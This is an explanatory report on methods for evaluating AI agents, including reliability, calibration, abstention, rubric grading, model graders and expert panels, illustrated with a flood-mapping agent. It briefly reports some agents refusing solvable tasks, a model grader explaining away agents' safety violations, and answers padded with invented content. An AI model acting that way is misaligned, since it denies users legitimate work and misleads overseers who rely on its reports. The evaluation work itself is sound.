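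The scores for order of actions are also hard to interpret. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. That makes their work harder to audit, but it does no harm if the flood agent checks cloud cover first on one run and the date first on the next. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave this metric out.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

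This may partly reflect how the score works. Weak agents already score high on robustness and get credit for failing consistently, so even the worst agent scored 0.69 overall and the best scored only 0.18 higher, whereas accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. A trend line for the overall score will therefore look flatter than one for accuracy, even if agents have become much better. The separate metrics are stronger evidence that some aspects of reliability have lagged, as the discrimination scores show.

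The newest models on the tracker in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Later models may be more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 desktop-computer tasks. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four and six tasks in none. Its accuracy was 87.2%, and its pass^5 was only about three points lower, at 84%. With a faster input and output system, accuracy was almost the same, at 86.8%, but pass^5 fell to 80%, so the software around the model still made some difference.

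Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that capable models will become reliable without anyone measuring reliability separately, and this result gives it some support. They reply that only 100% accuracy guarantees this, and that below it two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. I think they are right, but the difference in consistency matters less as accuracy approaches 100%. The GPT-6 Astra runs used the same prompt each time and did not test the model's confidence, so they don't show how reliable it is on the other dimensions.

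### Rewording, new formats and broken tools

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show how an agent performs when conditions change, so Rabanser and colleagues disturbed the tasks in three ways. For each disturbance, they divided the agent's accuracy by its normal accuracy and capped the score at 1.

- **Rewording:** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce.
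- **Format changes:** Tools returned the same information in another form, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00", or under renamed fields.
- **Faults:** The test software disrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar problems.

Most agents coped well with faults and new formats, but rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The team suggests that a misreading does less damage on τ-bench because only a few actions are valid there, whereas an agent that misreads a question on the open web can start an entirely different search. A coordinator typing at 3 a.m. will write less carefully than a benchmark designer, so the emergency service should test the flood agent with hurried, misspelt requests.

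The results on faults may be good partly because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time, so the agent would receive an error on only about 2% of all tool calls.

Ye and colleagues ran a harsher test, giving three models tools that failed or stalled on up to 60% of calls. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share it passed on all three fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, passing 56.5% of tasks on all three runs with faults, compared with about 71% without. A 60% failure rate would normally be extreme, but networks do fail in disasters. An agent that usually succeeds on at least one of three attempts is little help to a coordinator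 who needs the first attempt to work.

### Why safety is not part of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because severe failures are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an overall score. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so better consistency can't make up for worse safety.

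The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

But this score is also an average and can hide the same thing. One agent on the tracker has a safety score of 0.97, although it broke a rule in 6% of its tasks and the average severity was slightly above medium. The service should ask for the number of severe violations and read the log of each one. It should also allow for undetected violations, because GPT-4o did the checking in this study. When Ye and colleagues gave a model grader full transcripts, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combined checks had found.

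### Confidence and the choice of which cases to answer

An agent that sometimes fails is more useful if it gives some warning. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, then measured two properties of these ratings.

The first is *calibration*. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. To calculate the calibration error, evaluators sort the answers into bands by confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten bands. Evaluators find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

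The second is *discrimination*, the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. If it is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which answers are wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evaluators need both measures when confidence determines whether an agent acts, abstains or refers the case to someone else.

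The Brier-based score combines them:

score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the penalty for confident errors is large.

With useful confidence ratings, a service can let the agent answer only the cases above some cut-off. Suppose the flood agent answers 100 test questions. It gets 38 of 40 right at 95% confidence, 24 of 30 at 80%, 12 of 20 at 60% and 3 of 10 at 30%. It is perfectly calibrated, and the service has these options:

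| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases answered | Cases passed to an analyst | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 60 | 2 | 5% |
| 80% | 70 | 30 | 8 | 11% |
| 60% | 90 | 10 | 16 | 18% |
| 30% | 100 | 0 | 23 | 23% |

Lowering the cut-off from 95% to 80% spares the analysts 30 cases and adds six wrong answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how busy the analysts are and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Evaluators call the share of cases answered *coverage* and the error rate *risk*. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other.

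The method tolerates some miscalibration. If the agent stated 90% confidence for the group in which it was right 80% of the time, that group would still rank below the best one. The service could detect the overconfidence from the test cases and set its cut-off above 90% if it wanted to leave that group to analysts. But if confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, every cut-off gives about the same error rate and only reduces the amount of work the agent does.

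On τ-bench, answering only the high-confidence cases was no better than picking cases at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could pick out their better answers to some extent. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved in the same way, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker had 80.0% accuracy but scored only 0.54 for discrimination.

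Bad answer keys can distort these scores. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Predictability on τ-bench improved when the team removed the faulty tasks. The team relied on the agents' own ratings because users of commercial models usually can't see the internal probabilities. A separate model trained to predict failure might give better warnings.

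### Questions with no good answer

Even a perfect agent couldn't answer some questions, because the evidence doesn't exist. The valley may be under cloud, the satellite may not have passed over since the river flooded, or the image may be too coarse to show individual houses. The right response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count abstention in such cases as a success. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning.

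Few tests reward an agent for declining to answer a question that cannot be answered. Of the twelve satellite and map benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, only three had unanswerable tasks, and none measured calibration. On the other nine, an agent had nothing to gain by declining.

GeoBenchX, one of the three, has 123 solvable tasks and 79 unsolvable ones, and gives agents a tool for rejecting a task. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks, with a 55% success rate, but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 51% and rejected 90%. It therefore solved about five fewer tasks than Claude but attempted about 58 fewer unsolvable ones.

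o4-mini rejected about 28 of the solvable tasks, or 23%. The rejection score doesn't penalise these mistakes, so an agent that rejected every task would score 100%. Precision and recall, which evaluators use for tool choice, are better measures of abstention. About 71 of o4-mini's 99 rejections were correct, a precision of 72%, and it rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks, which is its recall.

Angelidis and colleagues also checked whether models that solve more tasks are better at abstaining. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

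| Benchmark | Models | Correlation between solving and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GeoBenchX | 8 | −0.25 |
| GeoNatureAgent | 9 | 0.33 |
| MapEval | 11 | 0.50 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and the paper concludes that capability does not predict abstention. That is a little too strong, because with 11 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to reach the usual standard of significance, and a real but moderate link could easily go undetected. MapEval's abstention scores also rest on only 20 questions. A buyer still can't infer from these results that an accurate agent will abstain when it should, and has to test for it.

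Asking an agent to try again doesn't solve the problem either. UnivEARTH has 408 yes-or-no questions about satellite data, and many first attempts produced no valid answer. Researchers gave the agents two more rounds in which to review their work and retry:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% → 64.5% | 15.7% → 26.0% | 0.72 → 0.71 |
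| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% → 59.8% | 9.6% → 15.7% | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 33.1% → 59.3% | 12.0% → 21.8% | 0.73 → 0.73 |

The retries produced many more correct answers but did not raise precision, the share of answers that were correct. Between 21% and 30% of the new answers were wrong, on questions where a coin toss would be right half the time. All the questions had answers, so the test shows how retries affect failed attempts, but not whether they would also push an agent to answer questions that cannot be answered.

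A service can write its own unanswerable tasks by changing solvable ones. It could ask the flood agent to measure the water in a clear scene, then in one where cloud covers the valley. The pair would show whether the agent is too bold and answers both, or too cautious and declines both. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has a paired design, unlike the 13 other benchmarks in its comparison. It also tests abstention partway through a task, which matters for the flood agent because it can't see the cloud until it has fetched the scene.

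### Does abstention make agents less useful?

Angelidis and colleagues argue that an agent that often declines requests can still be useful, because each service can choose its own point on the risk–coverage curve. They add that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths.

The first part of this answer works only if the agent's confidence separates good answers from bad ones, and on τ-bench it mostly didn't. The second part assumes an analyst is free to take the case, which may be true on a quiet night. In a flood covering three counties, with 200 requests waiting, a declined request could take hours, and a rough map might be better than none.

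When the agent declines a solvable case, people have to spend time on it. The service should count these cases and measure the time spent on them. It can also reduce the burden by requiring the agent to say why it declined and what would help. For example, "Cloud covers the valley, and the next radar pass is at 06:10" helps the coordinator plan.

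## Rubrics and model graders for professional work

Much professional work, like the flood agent's damage map, is too open-ended for an answer key, but evaluators can still check parts of it. Consulting reports and answers to patients' questions are examples. Evaluators usually divide the assessment into criteria, have a person or model mark each one, and combine the marks into a score or verdict.

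### Building a rubric

Experts start by writing the criteria. A useful criterion describes something a marker can find in the work. "The map marks areas hidden by cloud as unknown" is better than "the map is careful", because two markers are more likely to agree on it.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested research agents on management consulting tasks. They first drafted seven general criteria and extra ones for each type of task. A consultant with more than 15 years' experience then cut the seven to five so that markers wouldn't judge the same quality twice, and the task-specific criteria became yes-or-no checks. The five criteria cover the accuracy of facts and sources, reasoning, relevance, execution of calculations and other operations, and format. Markers score each criterion from 0 to 3, using a written description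 of each score.

Even this rubric has gaps and overlaps. For execution, a mark of 2 allows calculation errors below 5%, and a mark of 1 is for results off by 10% or more, so a result off by 7% fits neither. The marks for reasoning and execution had a correlation of 0.75, which suggests that an agent that calculates badly often loses points on both.

Evaluators can also derive criteria from an expert's model answer. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, took 615 questions from 238 business-school cases and automatically turned each instructor's solution into a checklist. The checklists average about 14 equally weighted items. This is much cheaper than asking experts to write every criterion, but each checklist reflects one instructor's view of the case, so an answer that recommends a different but defensible strategy may lose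 marks.

Detailed criteria take a lot of work. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, wrote 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task took experts an estimated 9 to 18 hours to create, including building a grading program that combines fixed checks with model judgements. Claude Code wrote the first draft of each program, and every draft contained mistakes or missed steps. People corrected the drafts by running them on a finished, human-made example.

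### How an average can hide a disqualifying fault

Experts also decide how much each criterion counts and which faults should fail the work whatever its other merits. Suppose the emergency service marks damage maps from 0 to 3 on five weighted criteria and sets its gate at 80 points out of 100:

| Criterion | Weight | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood outline matches the imagery | 30 | 3 | 2 |
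| Flooded and destroyed houses look different | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Areas hidden by cloud are marked unknown | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Blocked roads are marked | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Imagery is dated and the legend is clear | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **85** | **77** |

Map A passes even though it shows a cloud-covered village as dry, which may lead the coordinator to send no boat there. Map B is less precise and fails, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the village.

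The service could raise the weight of the cloud criterion above 20, which would bring map A below 80. But every other criterion would then count for less, and map A would pass again if the gate were lowered slightly. A safer rule is to fail any map that scores 0 for cloud, regardless of its total.

Ye and colleagues do something similar in Claw-Eval, where safety multiplies the rest of the score:

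score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from errors)

In Claw-Eval, an agent with a safety score of 0 gets 0 overall, however well it did the task. An agent with a safety score of 0.5 can't get more than 0.5 overall, which is below the pass mark of 0.75.

Disqualifying faults make marking errors more serious, because one mistaken 0 fails a good map. In the consulting benchmark, a second expert prioritised checking the zeros. The service should do the same and also check some maps that received no zero, since missing a fault is more dangerous than marking one by mistake.

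### The consulting benchmark

Asthana and colleagues published their benchmark in May 2026. It tests three research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each prompt, the agent receives a few company files and must produce work such as a memo or a costed recommendation.

Most prompts contain a trap. In one, a client must choose between a fixed freight contract for $9.9 million and the spot market. A policy file lists marine fuel at $400 a ton, but its rules require the current market price, which is $620. The spot market would cost $8.19 million at $400 but $9.97 million at $620, so the client should sign the contract. An agent that copies the first plausible price, $400, would confidently recommend the more expensive option.

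Traps are hard to write, though. The two options cost the same when fuel is about $611 a ton, which falls within the published solution's expected price range of roughly $600 to $650. If fuel cost $605 on the day of the test, an agent that did everything right would recommend the spot market and be marked wrong. Another published solution gives 103 rupees times 1.5 million units as 154.5 crore, but a crore is ten million, so the correct figure is 15.45 crore. An experienced consultant had vetted the prompts and their checks, so expert review alone doesn't make an answer key reliable.

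The benchmark accepts a response if it meets two conditions:

1. The expert's average mark on the five criteria is at least 2.5 out of 3.
2. The response passes at least 80% of its yes-or-no checks, of which there are about 14 per prompt.

The checks are simple enough for a program, although experts seem to have entered the marks by hand.

A further rule rejects any response that scores 0 on any criterion. It never changed a verdict, and Asthana and colleagues keep it as a safeguard against failures that their data doesn't yet contain. But it can't change future verdicts either, because even with 3s on the other four criteria, a response with a 0 averages only 2.4 and already fails the first condition.

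A response with a serious fault could still meet the rule. With 14 checks, a response can fail two and stay above 80%, and no check is compulsory, not even the one on the final answer. A response could also score 1 for accuracy and 3 for everything else, which averages 2.6. That didn't happen in this study, where all accepted responses scored at least 2 on every criterion. An emergency service that copied the rule should make its most important checks compulsory.

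The benchmark has 42 prompts, and all three agents failed on 28 of them (66.7%). Of the 126 responses, 35 passed at least 80% of their yes-or-no checks, but only 17 of those also got high enough marks from experts on the rubric. Using the checks alone would therefore have passed about twice as many responses.

The results also show how much the ranking depends on the measure. The composite score averages the percentage of checks passed and the percentage of rubric points earned, but it falls to 0 if any criterion gets a 0.

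| | Claude Opus 4.6 | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average composite score | 42.0 | 62.6 | 56.9 |
| Responses accepted | 9.5% | 9.5% | 21.4% |
| Responses with a 0 on any criterion | 33.3% | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| Required files produced | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

o3 had the best average but tied for the lowest acceptance rate, because its work was often mediocre and rarely terrible. Gemini's work varied more, so more of it was good enough to accept. A buyer who wants drafts to edit might choose o3, and one who wants finished work might choose Gemini. But the differences in acceptance are not statistically significant, and newer models have since replaced all three.

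The composite score matched the expert's choice of best agent on 38 of 42 prompts (90.5%). The experts were former consultants from firms such as McKinsey and the Big Four accountancies. One expert marked each response, and a second checked that the marks were defensible.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the composite comes from the expert's own rubric marks, so a high figure mostly shows that the experts' marks were consistent with their written comments. The agreement is also about which agent did best, and on most prompts even the best response failed. Because no two experts marked the same response independently, the study doesn't show how often another consultant would have reached the same verdict.

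### How closely model graders match people

Experts are too slow and expensive to mark every run, so many evaluators use model graders. They usually validate a grader by comparing its marks with people's marks on the same work.

The closest match, from the Mayo Clinic, is *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), which studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Its model grader put each exchange into one of four classes, depending on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly.

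The table compares this grader with those in the business-case and web-research studies. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Spearman's correlation measures only how similarly the grader and the people rank the work.

| Study | What the grader decides | Human reference | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Share of a checklist that an answer meets | Three annotators, each with their own rubric | 10 answers | Spearman 0.54 |
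| Gill and colleagues | Pass or fail on one step of a task | One expert | 100 judgements | Kappa 0.64 |
| Collaco and colleagues | One of four classes | Consensus of two physicians, with a third if needed | 1,285 exchanges | Kappa 0.852 |

These figures can't be used to rank the graders, partly because they measure different things. A grader that scored every answer 20 points too high could still have a perfect Spearman correlation. The samples also differ greatly in size. If the ten business answers count as ten independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for 0.54 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.87. The interval for the web-research figure is roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

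The tasks explain much of the remaining difference. The Mayo grader marked short exchanges using a decision tree, worked examples and approved clinical guidance. The team refined the grader's instructions on 132 simulated questions, then left them unchanged for the real ones. The physicians used the same four classes and settled their disagreements before the comparison, which made the human marks less noisy.

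The business annotators each wrote their own rubric before they saw the automated one, so part of their disagreement is about what a good answer should contain. Even a perfect grader could not match all three annotators when they wanted different things. The annotators found almost all the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of assignments they preferred the automated score to their own or thought it just as good.

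A model grader's performance can also depend on the criterion. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, who tested several model graders on answers to community health workers. The best grader matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. A single agreement figure for the whole rubric would not have shown that it failed to match them on the other seven.

Program checks, as well as model judgements, may lower agreement with the expert. In the web-research study, Gill and colleagues found 82% agreement with the expert on a mixed sample of steps, and 89% on a separate sample marked only by models. With 100 judgements in each sample, the difference may be chance. Even so, a program that checks for a "dark-orange" title works only if someone has correctly decided which shades count.

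### Evidence the grader needs

A grader also needs evidence of what the agent did. In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues compared their full grading pipeline, which combines fixed rules with model judgements, with a single model grader. The model grader received the transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the grading program's code, but not the server logs or the snapshots of the environment taken after each run.

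This grader, mentioned earlier, missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the pipeline found in more than 2,000 runs of five models. It also missed 15 of 118 failures to cope with faulty tools (13%). Two people then reviewed the 12 safety cases and 15 tool cases in dispute, with all the evidence but without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the pipeline on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 tool cases.

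Missing evidence only partly explains this. The pipeline detects safety violations by matching the inputs of tool calls against fixed rules, and those inputs were in the transcript. According to Ye and colleagues, the model grader could not apply the rules reliably and sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. Giving it the logs would help, but a program should still check any rule it can apply. If the flood agent must never send a draft map to rescue teams, the service should search the message log for such a map rather than ask a model whether the agent behaved safely.

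The true share of missed violations may be higher than 44%, because the count leaves out any that the pipeline missed too.

In the same benchmark, model graders gave exactly the same score as people on 95% of 300 rubric items. These findings are compatible because the 300 items called for open-ended judgements, such as the quality of a text, while the safety violations were rare breaches of fixed rules. Rare faults also barely affect an agreement rate. A grader that never reported a violation would have been right about safety on nearly 99% of the runs.

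### Shared blind spots, leniency and padding

Critics of model graders worry that a grader will make the same mistakes as the agent. This objection applies to the Mayo study because the assistant and its grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model has learned a wrong fasting time, it may give the wrong time to a patient and then mark the answer as correct. The grader could consult approved guidance, which reduces the risk, but some of the assistant's errors may have come from the same guidance. The grader passed 35 answers that the physicians had marked wrong. Since the team tried no other model as a grader, nobody can tell how many of those errors occurred because the grader and the assistant used the same model.

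One response is to use several graders from different developers. Patel and colleagues had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark the same answers. All three graders ranked the tested models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 35% of individual questions. Using a different grader would probably not change which model scores highest on a large test, but it could easily change the grade for a single damage map.

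Evaluators can also combine the graders' verdicts. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which a jury of models checked facts in clinical summaries. The jury agreed with a panel of physicians at a kappa of about 0.81 and did no worse than a single human evaluator. But a jury only helps if its members make different mistakes. If all three have learned the same outdated fasting rule, their agreement will make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

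Leniency is another common concern. The Mayo grader passed 9.8% of the bad answers (35 of 357) and failed 5.4% of the good ones (50 of 928), so a bad answer was nearly twice as likely to get the wrong verdict. The raw error counts make the grader look cautious only because there were far more good answers than bad. For a gate, the 9.8% matters more, because those answers are false passes.

The grader's errors nearly cancelled out in the total. Physicians judged 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the grader marked 71.1% correct. The grader is therefore well suited to tracking the assistant's overall accuracy from month to month, but less suited to approving individual answers for patients. Its makers recommend it for screening, with physicians reviewing uncertain or risky cases.

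Rubrics can also reward padding. The business-case checklists give credit for each expected point and take nothing off for false or irrelevant statements elsewhere in the answer, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. A long answer that mentions every possible consideration has more chances to earn credit, and it loses no credit for an invented figure unless a checklist item covers it. Collaco and colleagues note that model graders are known to be biased toward long, polished answers, but they did not test for this.

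Asthana and colleagues' relevance criterion deals with padding directly, and it seems to be needed. In the experts' comments, they found complaints about irrelevant or forbidden material in Claude's work on 34 of 42 prompts. An emergency service could test its own grader by adding a page of true but useless text to a damage report. If the score goes up, the grader or the rubric is rewarding length.

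High partial scores can hide important omissions. On the business cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The newer and larger Claude Fable 5 did about the same, at 88.0% and 50.9%. Patel and colleagues describe such answers as strong drafts that still need review, though they add that meeting every criterion may be an unreasonable standard for subjective questions. In the web-research study, the best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of tasks. Some of the documents were unusable because the agents failed visual steps, even though they had passed more than half of the other steps.

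A rubric can also omit something important, which even a perfect grader won't catch. Ye and colleagues had two people audit the rubrics for 180 tasks, and the auditors judged that 96% covered the main conditions for success and 94% measured the intended ability. These results are reassuring, but auditors can only find the omissions they think of. Another way to find omissions is to ask experts for an overall verdict and study the cases where it differs from the rubric score. On the four consulting prompts where the composite and the expert chose different agents, the experts had mostly given more weight to accurate data than the formula did, which is a reason to change the formula.

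### Validating a grader before using it

The best way to answer all these objections is to test the grader on work that people have already marked. Collaco and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Croxford and colleagues (2025), who found that adding a model to a group of human raters of clinical summaries, or replacing one rater with it, did not significantly change how reliable the ratings were. But the result applies only to that model, those instructions and that kind of summary, so a service that changes any of these needs to validate the grader again.

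The sample must include enough bad work. Suppose analysts mark 200 of the flood agent's maps and find only ten with a disqualifying fault. If the grader catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 faulty maps and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 10%. The service may have to make some faulty maps itself, for example by colouring a cloud-covered village as dry. It could also use these maps to check whether several graders miss the same faults.

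The service should then look at the results for each criterion separately. A program can check that the imagery has a date, and a model grader might prove reliable at judging whether the legend is clear. If the grader often misses villages hidden by cloud, an analyst should mark that criterion on every map.

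## Judgement by expert panels

Rubrics work when evaluators can list in advance what good work contains. For the flood agent's advice on rescue teams, they can list only part of it. Whether the first boat should go to forty people in a care home or to six on nearby roofs depends on how experienced coordinators weigh the two needs. In a panel study, several such coordinators judge the agent's advice directly.

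### Designing a panel study

The organisers first choose cases that resemble the agent's future work. Random sampling from past work is a good default. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled patient records at Lausanne University Hospital and checked that features such as length of stay matched the hospital's wider data.

Test-writers often tidy up their cases to make them easier to judge, which can also make them easier to solve. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI-made documents with human ones. Each prompt contains all the background the task needs. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Coordinators in a flood also leave out a lot, so the emergency service should keep its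 requests as people wrote them.

The judges should be people who do the job in question and had no part in building the agent. Several of them need to judge the same cases independently so that researchers can measure how much they disagree. In one part of the Lausanne study, four clinicians each marked different translated letters, so the researchers could compare only the clinicians' average marks.

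Blinding means hiding from the judges who or what produced the work. Judges who know may be harsher or kinder to a machine. Removing names is often not enough. Patwardhan and colleagues took model names out of the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The emergency service could put all the plans into its standard dispatch form. It could then test the blinding by asking the panel to guess which plans came from the agent, and treat the blinding as failed if most guesses are right.

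Judges can score each piece of work on its own or compare two pieces for the same case and choose the better one. Choosing is often easier than applying a scale consistently, but it doesn't show whether the losing piece was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% unfit for use. They rated just under half acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and preferred GPT-5's work in the remaining 23%.

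Rubric scores and paired comparisons can also rank agents differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had the highest rubric score, 66.1%, on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Another model scored 61.2% on the rubric but had a slightly higher head-to-head rating, 1800 to 1785. A service can use paired comparisons to choose between two agents, but it needs an absolute judgement to decide whether advice is safe to follow.

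Whichever method they use, the organisers should include a human comparison arm, in which people who do the job answer the same cases. If a panel approves 80% of the flood agent's plans, the service can't interpret that figure until it knows whether the panel approves 95% or 70% of the human coordinators' plans.

Finally, the organisers need a rule for ties before they see any results. An odd number of judges can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but in paired comparisons judges may call the two pieces equal, and the score depends on how the organisers count these verdicts. Suppose the agent and the coordinators are equally good and 20% of pairs are ties. The agent then wins 40% and loses 40%. It scores 50% if a tie counts as half a win, but 60% if a tie counts as a full win. A "win or tie" rate of 50% would therefore mean that the agent is somewhat worse than the coordinators.

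### Cohen's kappa

Two coordinators separately read the same 100 rescue plans and accept or reject each one:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **First rejects** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 75 plans, but they would have agreed on many of these by luck. The first coordinator accepts 60% of plans and the second accepts 65%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 39% of plans (0.60 × 0.65) and both would reject 14% (0.40 × 0.35), so they would agree on 53%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

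κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. A common convention calls 0.47 "moderate".

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. If each coordinator accepted only four of 100 plans from a much worse agent, and only one of those plans was the same, they would agree on 94 plans, accepting one and rejecting 93. Chance agreement would be 92.3%, so kappa would be only 0.22.

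Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided marks. For these 100 plans it is about 0.94. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. AC1 is high because the coordinators agree about nearly all the bad plans. They hardly agree about which plans are good. Of the seven plans that at least one of them accepted, both accepted only one. If the gate is meant to pick out plans worth following, the service should look at those seven.

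### What disagreement does to a score

On GDPval, two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Judges who picked win, tie or loss at random with equal probability would score 56%. Agreement beyond chance would then be about 0.34, although the true figure depends on how often the experts chose each verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less applicable because their marks are ordered from loss to tie to win, but they could have reported a weighted kappa, which handles ordered marks.

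Disagreement of this size limits scores. Suppose the flood agent always gives exactly the advice one excellent coordinator would give, and her colleagues approve 75% of her plans. The agent will also score 75%, and it can't score higher by becoming more like her. If a rival agent scores 85% with the same panel, it may have better judgement, or it may have been tuned to what these panellists like. A second panel could help distinguish these explanations.

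The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. One coordinator may have overlooked a closed bridge, and adding panellists makes such slips less likely to decide the verdict. Another may be stricter than everyone else, and training on shared examples can reduce that difference. But some coordinators will always put the six people on the roofs first, because they are in more immediate danger, and others will put the forty residents first. Adding panellists won't settle that disagreement. If the service records a 3–2 vote only as "correct", it loses the fact that two experienced people would have done something else.

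It helps to ask each panellist whether they would have chosen the agent's plan and, separately, whether a competent coordinator could defend it. An agent can do well on the second question even when the panel is split on the first.

### An oncology agent from tool use to treatment advice

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one agent on tasks ranging from tool calls to open-ended advice about cancer treatment. The agent ran on GPT-4, and its tools included models for detecting genetic changes in images of tissue, a program that outlines tumours in scans, a calculator, a database of cancer mutations and web search. After using these tools, it searched about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations. For one patient, it outlined a tumour in two scans,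 compared the areas and calculated that the tumour had grown by a factor of 3.89.

The researchers wrote 20 fictional patient cases, mostly about cancers of the digestive system, and added real scans and tissue images. Each case combined several tasks.

They determined in advance that the cases required 64 tool uses, of which GPT-4 completed 56. They gave the same cases to two open-weight models, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which completed 39.1% and 7.8% of the required uses. Llama often chose the right tool but supplied unusable arguments, and it also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed. The researchers then dropped both models, so the tool stage acted as a gate. They made this decision after seeing the results, but the gap was so wide that almost any sensible pass mark would have excluded both models. No panel marked the two models' treatment advice, so the study can't show whether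 their judgement was as poor as their tool use.

Four clinicians with expertise in oncology evaluated GPT-4's answers. The researchers split long answers into 245 short responses, each ending at a citation or a change of topic, so that the clinicians could mark them. The clinicians marked each response as correct, wrong or harmful. They also looked for 109 expected statements, such as a particular combination of drugs, and checked 257 citations against their sources.

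| What was checked | Count | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tools used | 56 of 64 | 87.5% | 77–94% |
| Responses correct | 223 of 245 | 91.0% | 87–94% |
| Responses wrong | 16 of 245 | 6.5% | 4–10% |
| Responses harmful | 6 of 245 | 2.4% | 1–5% |
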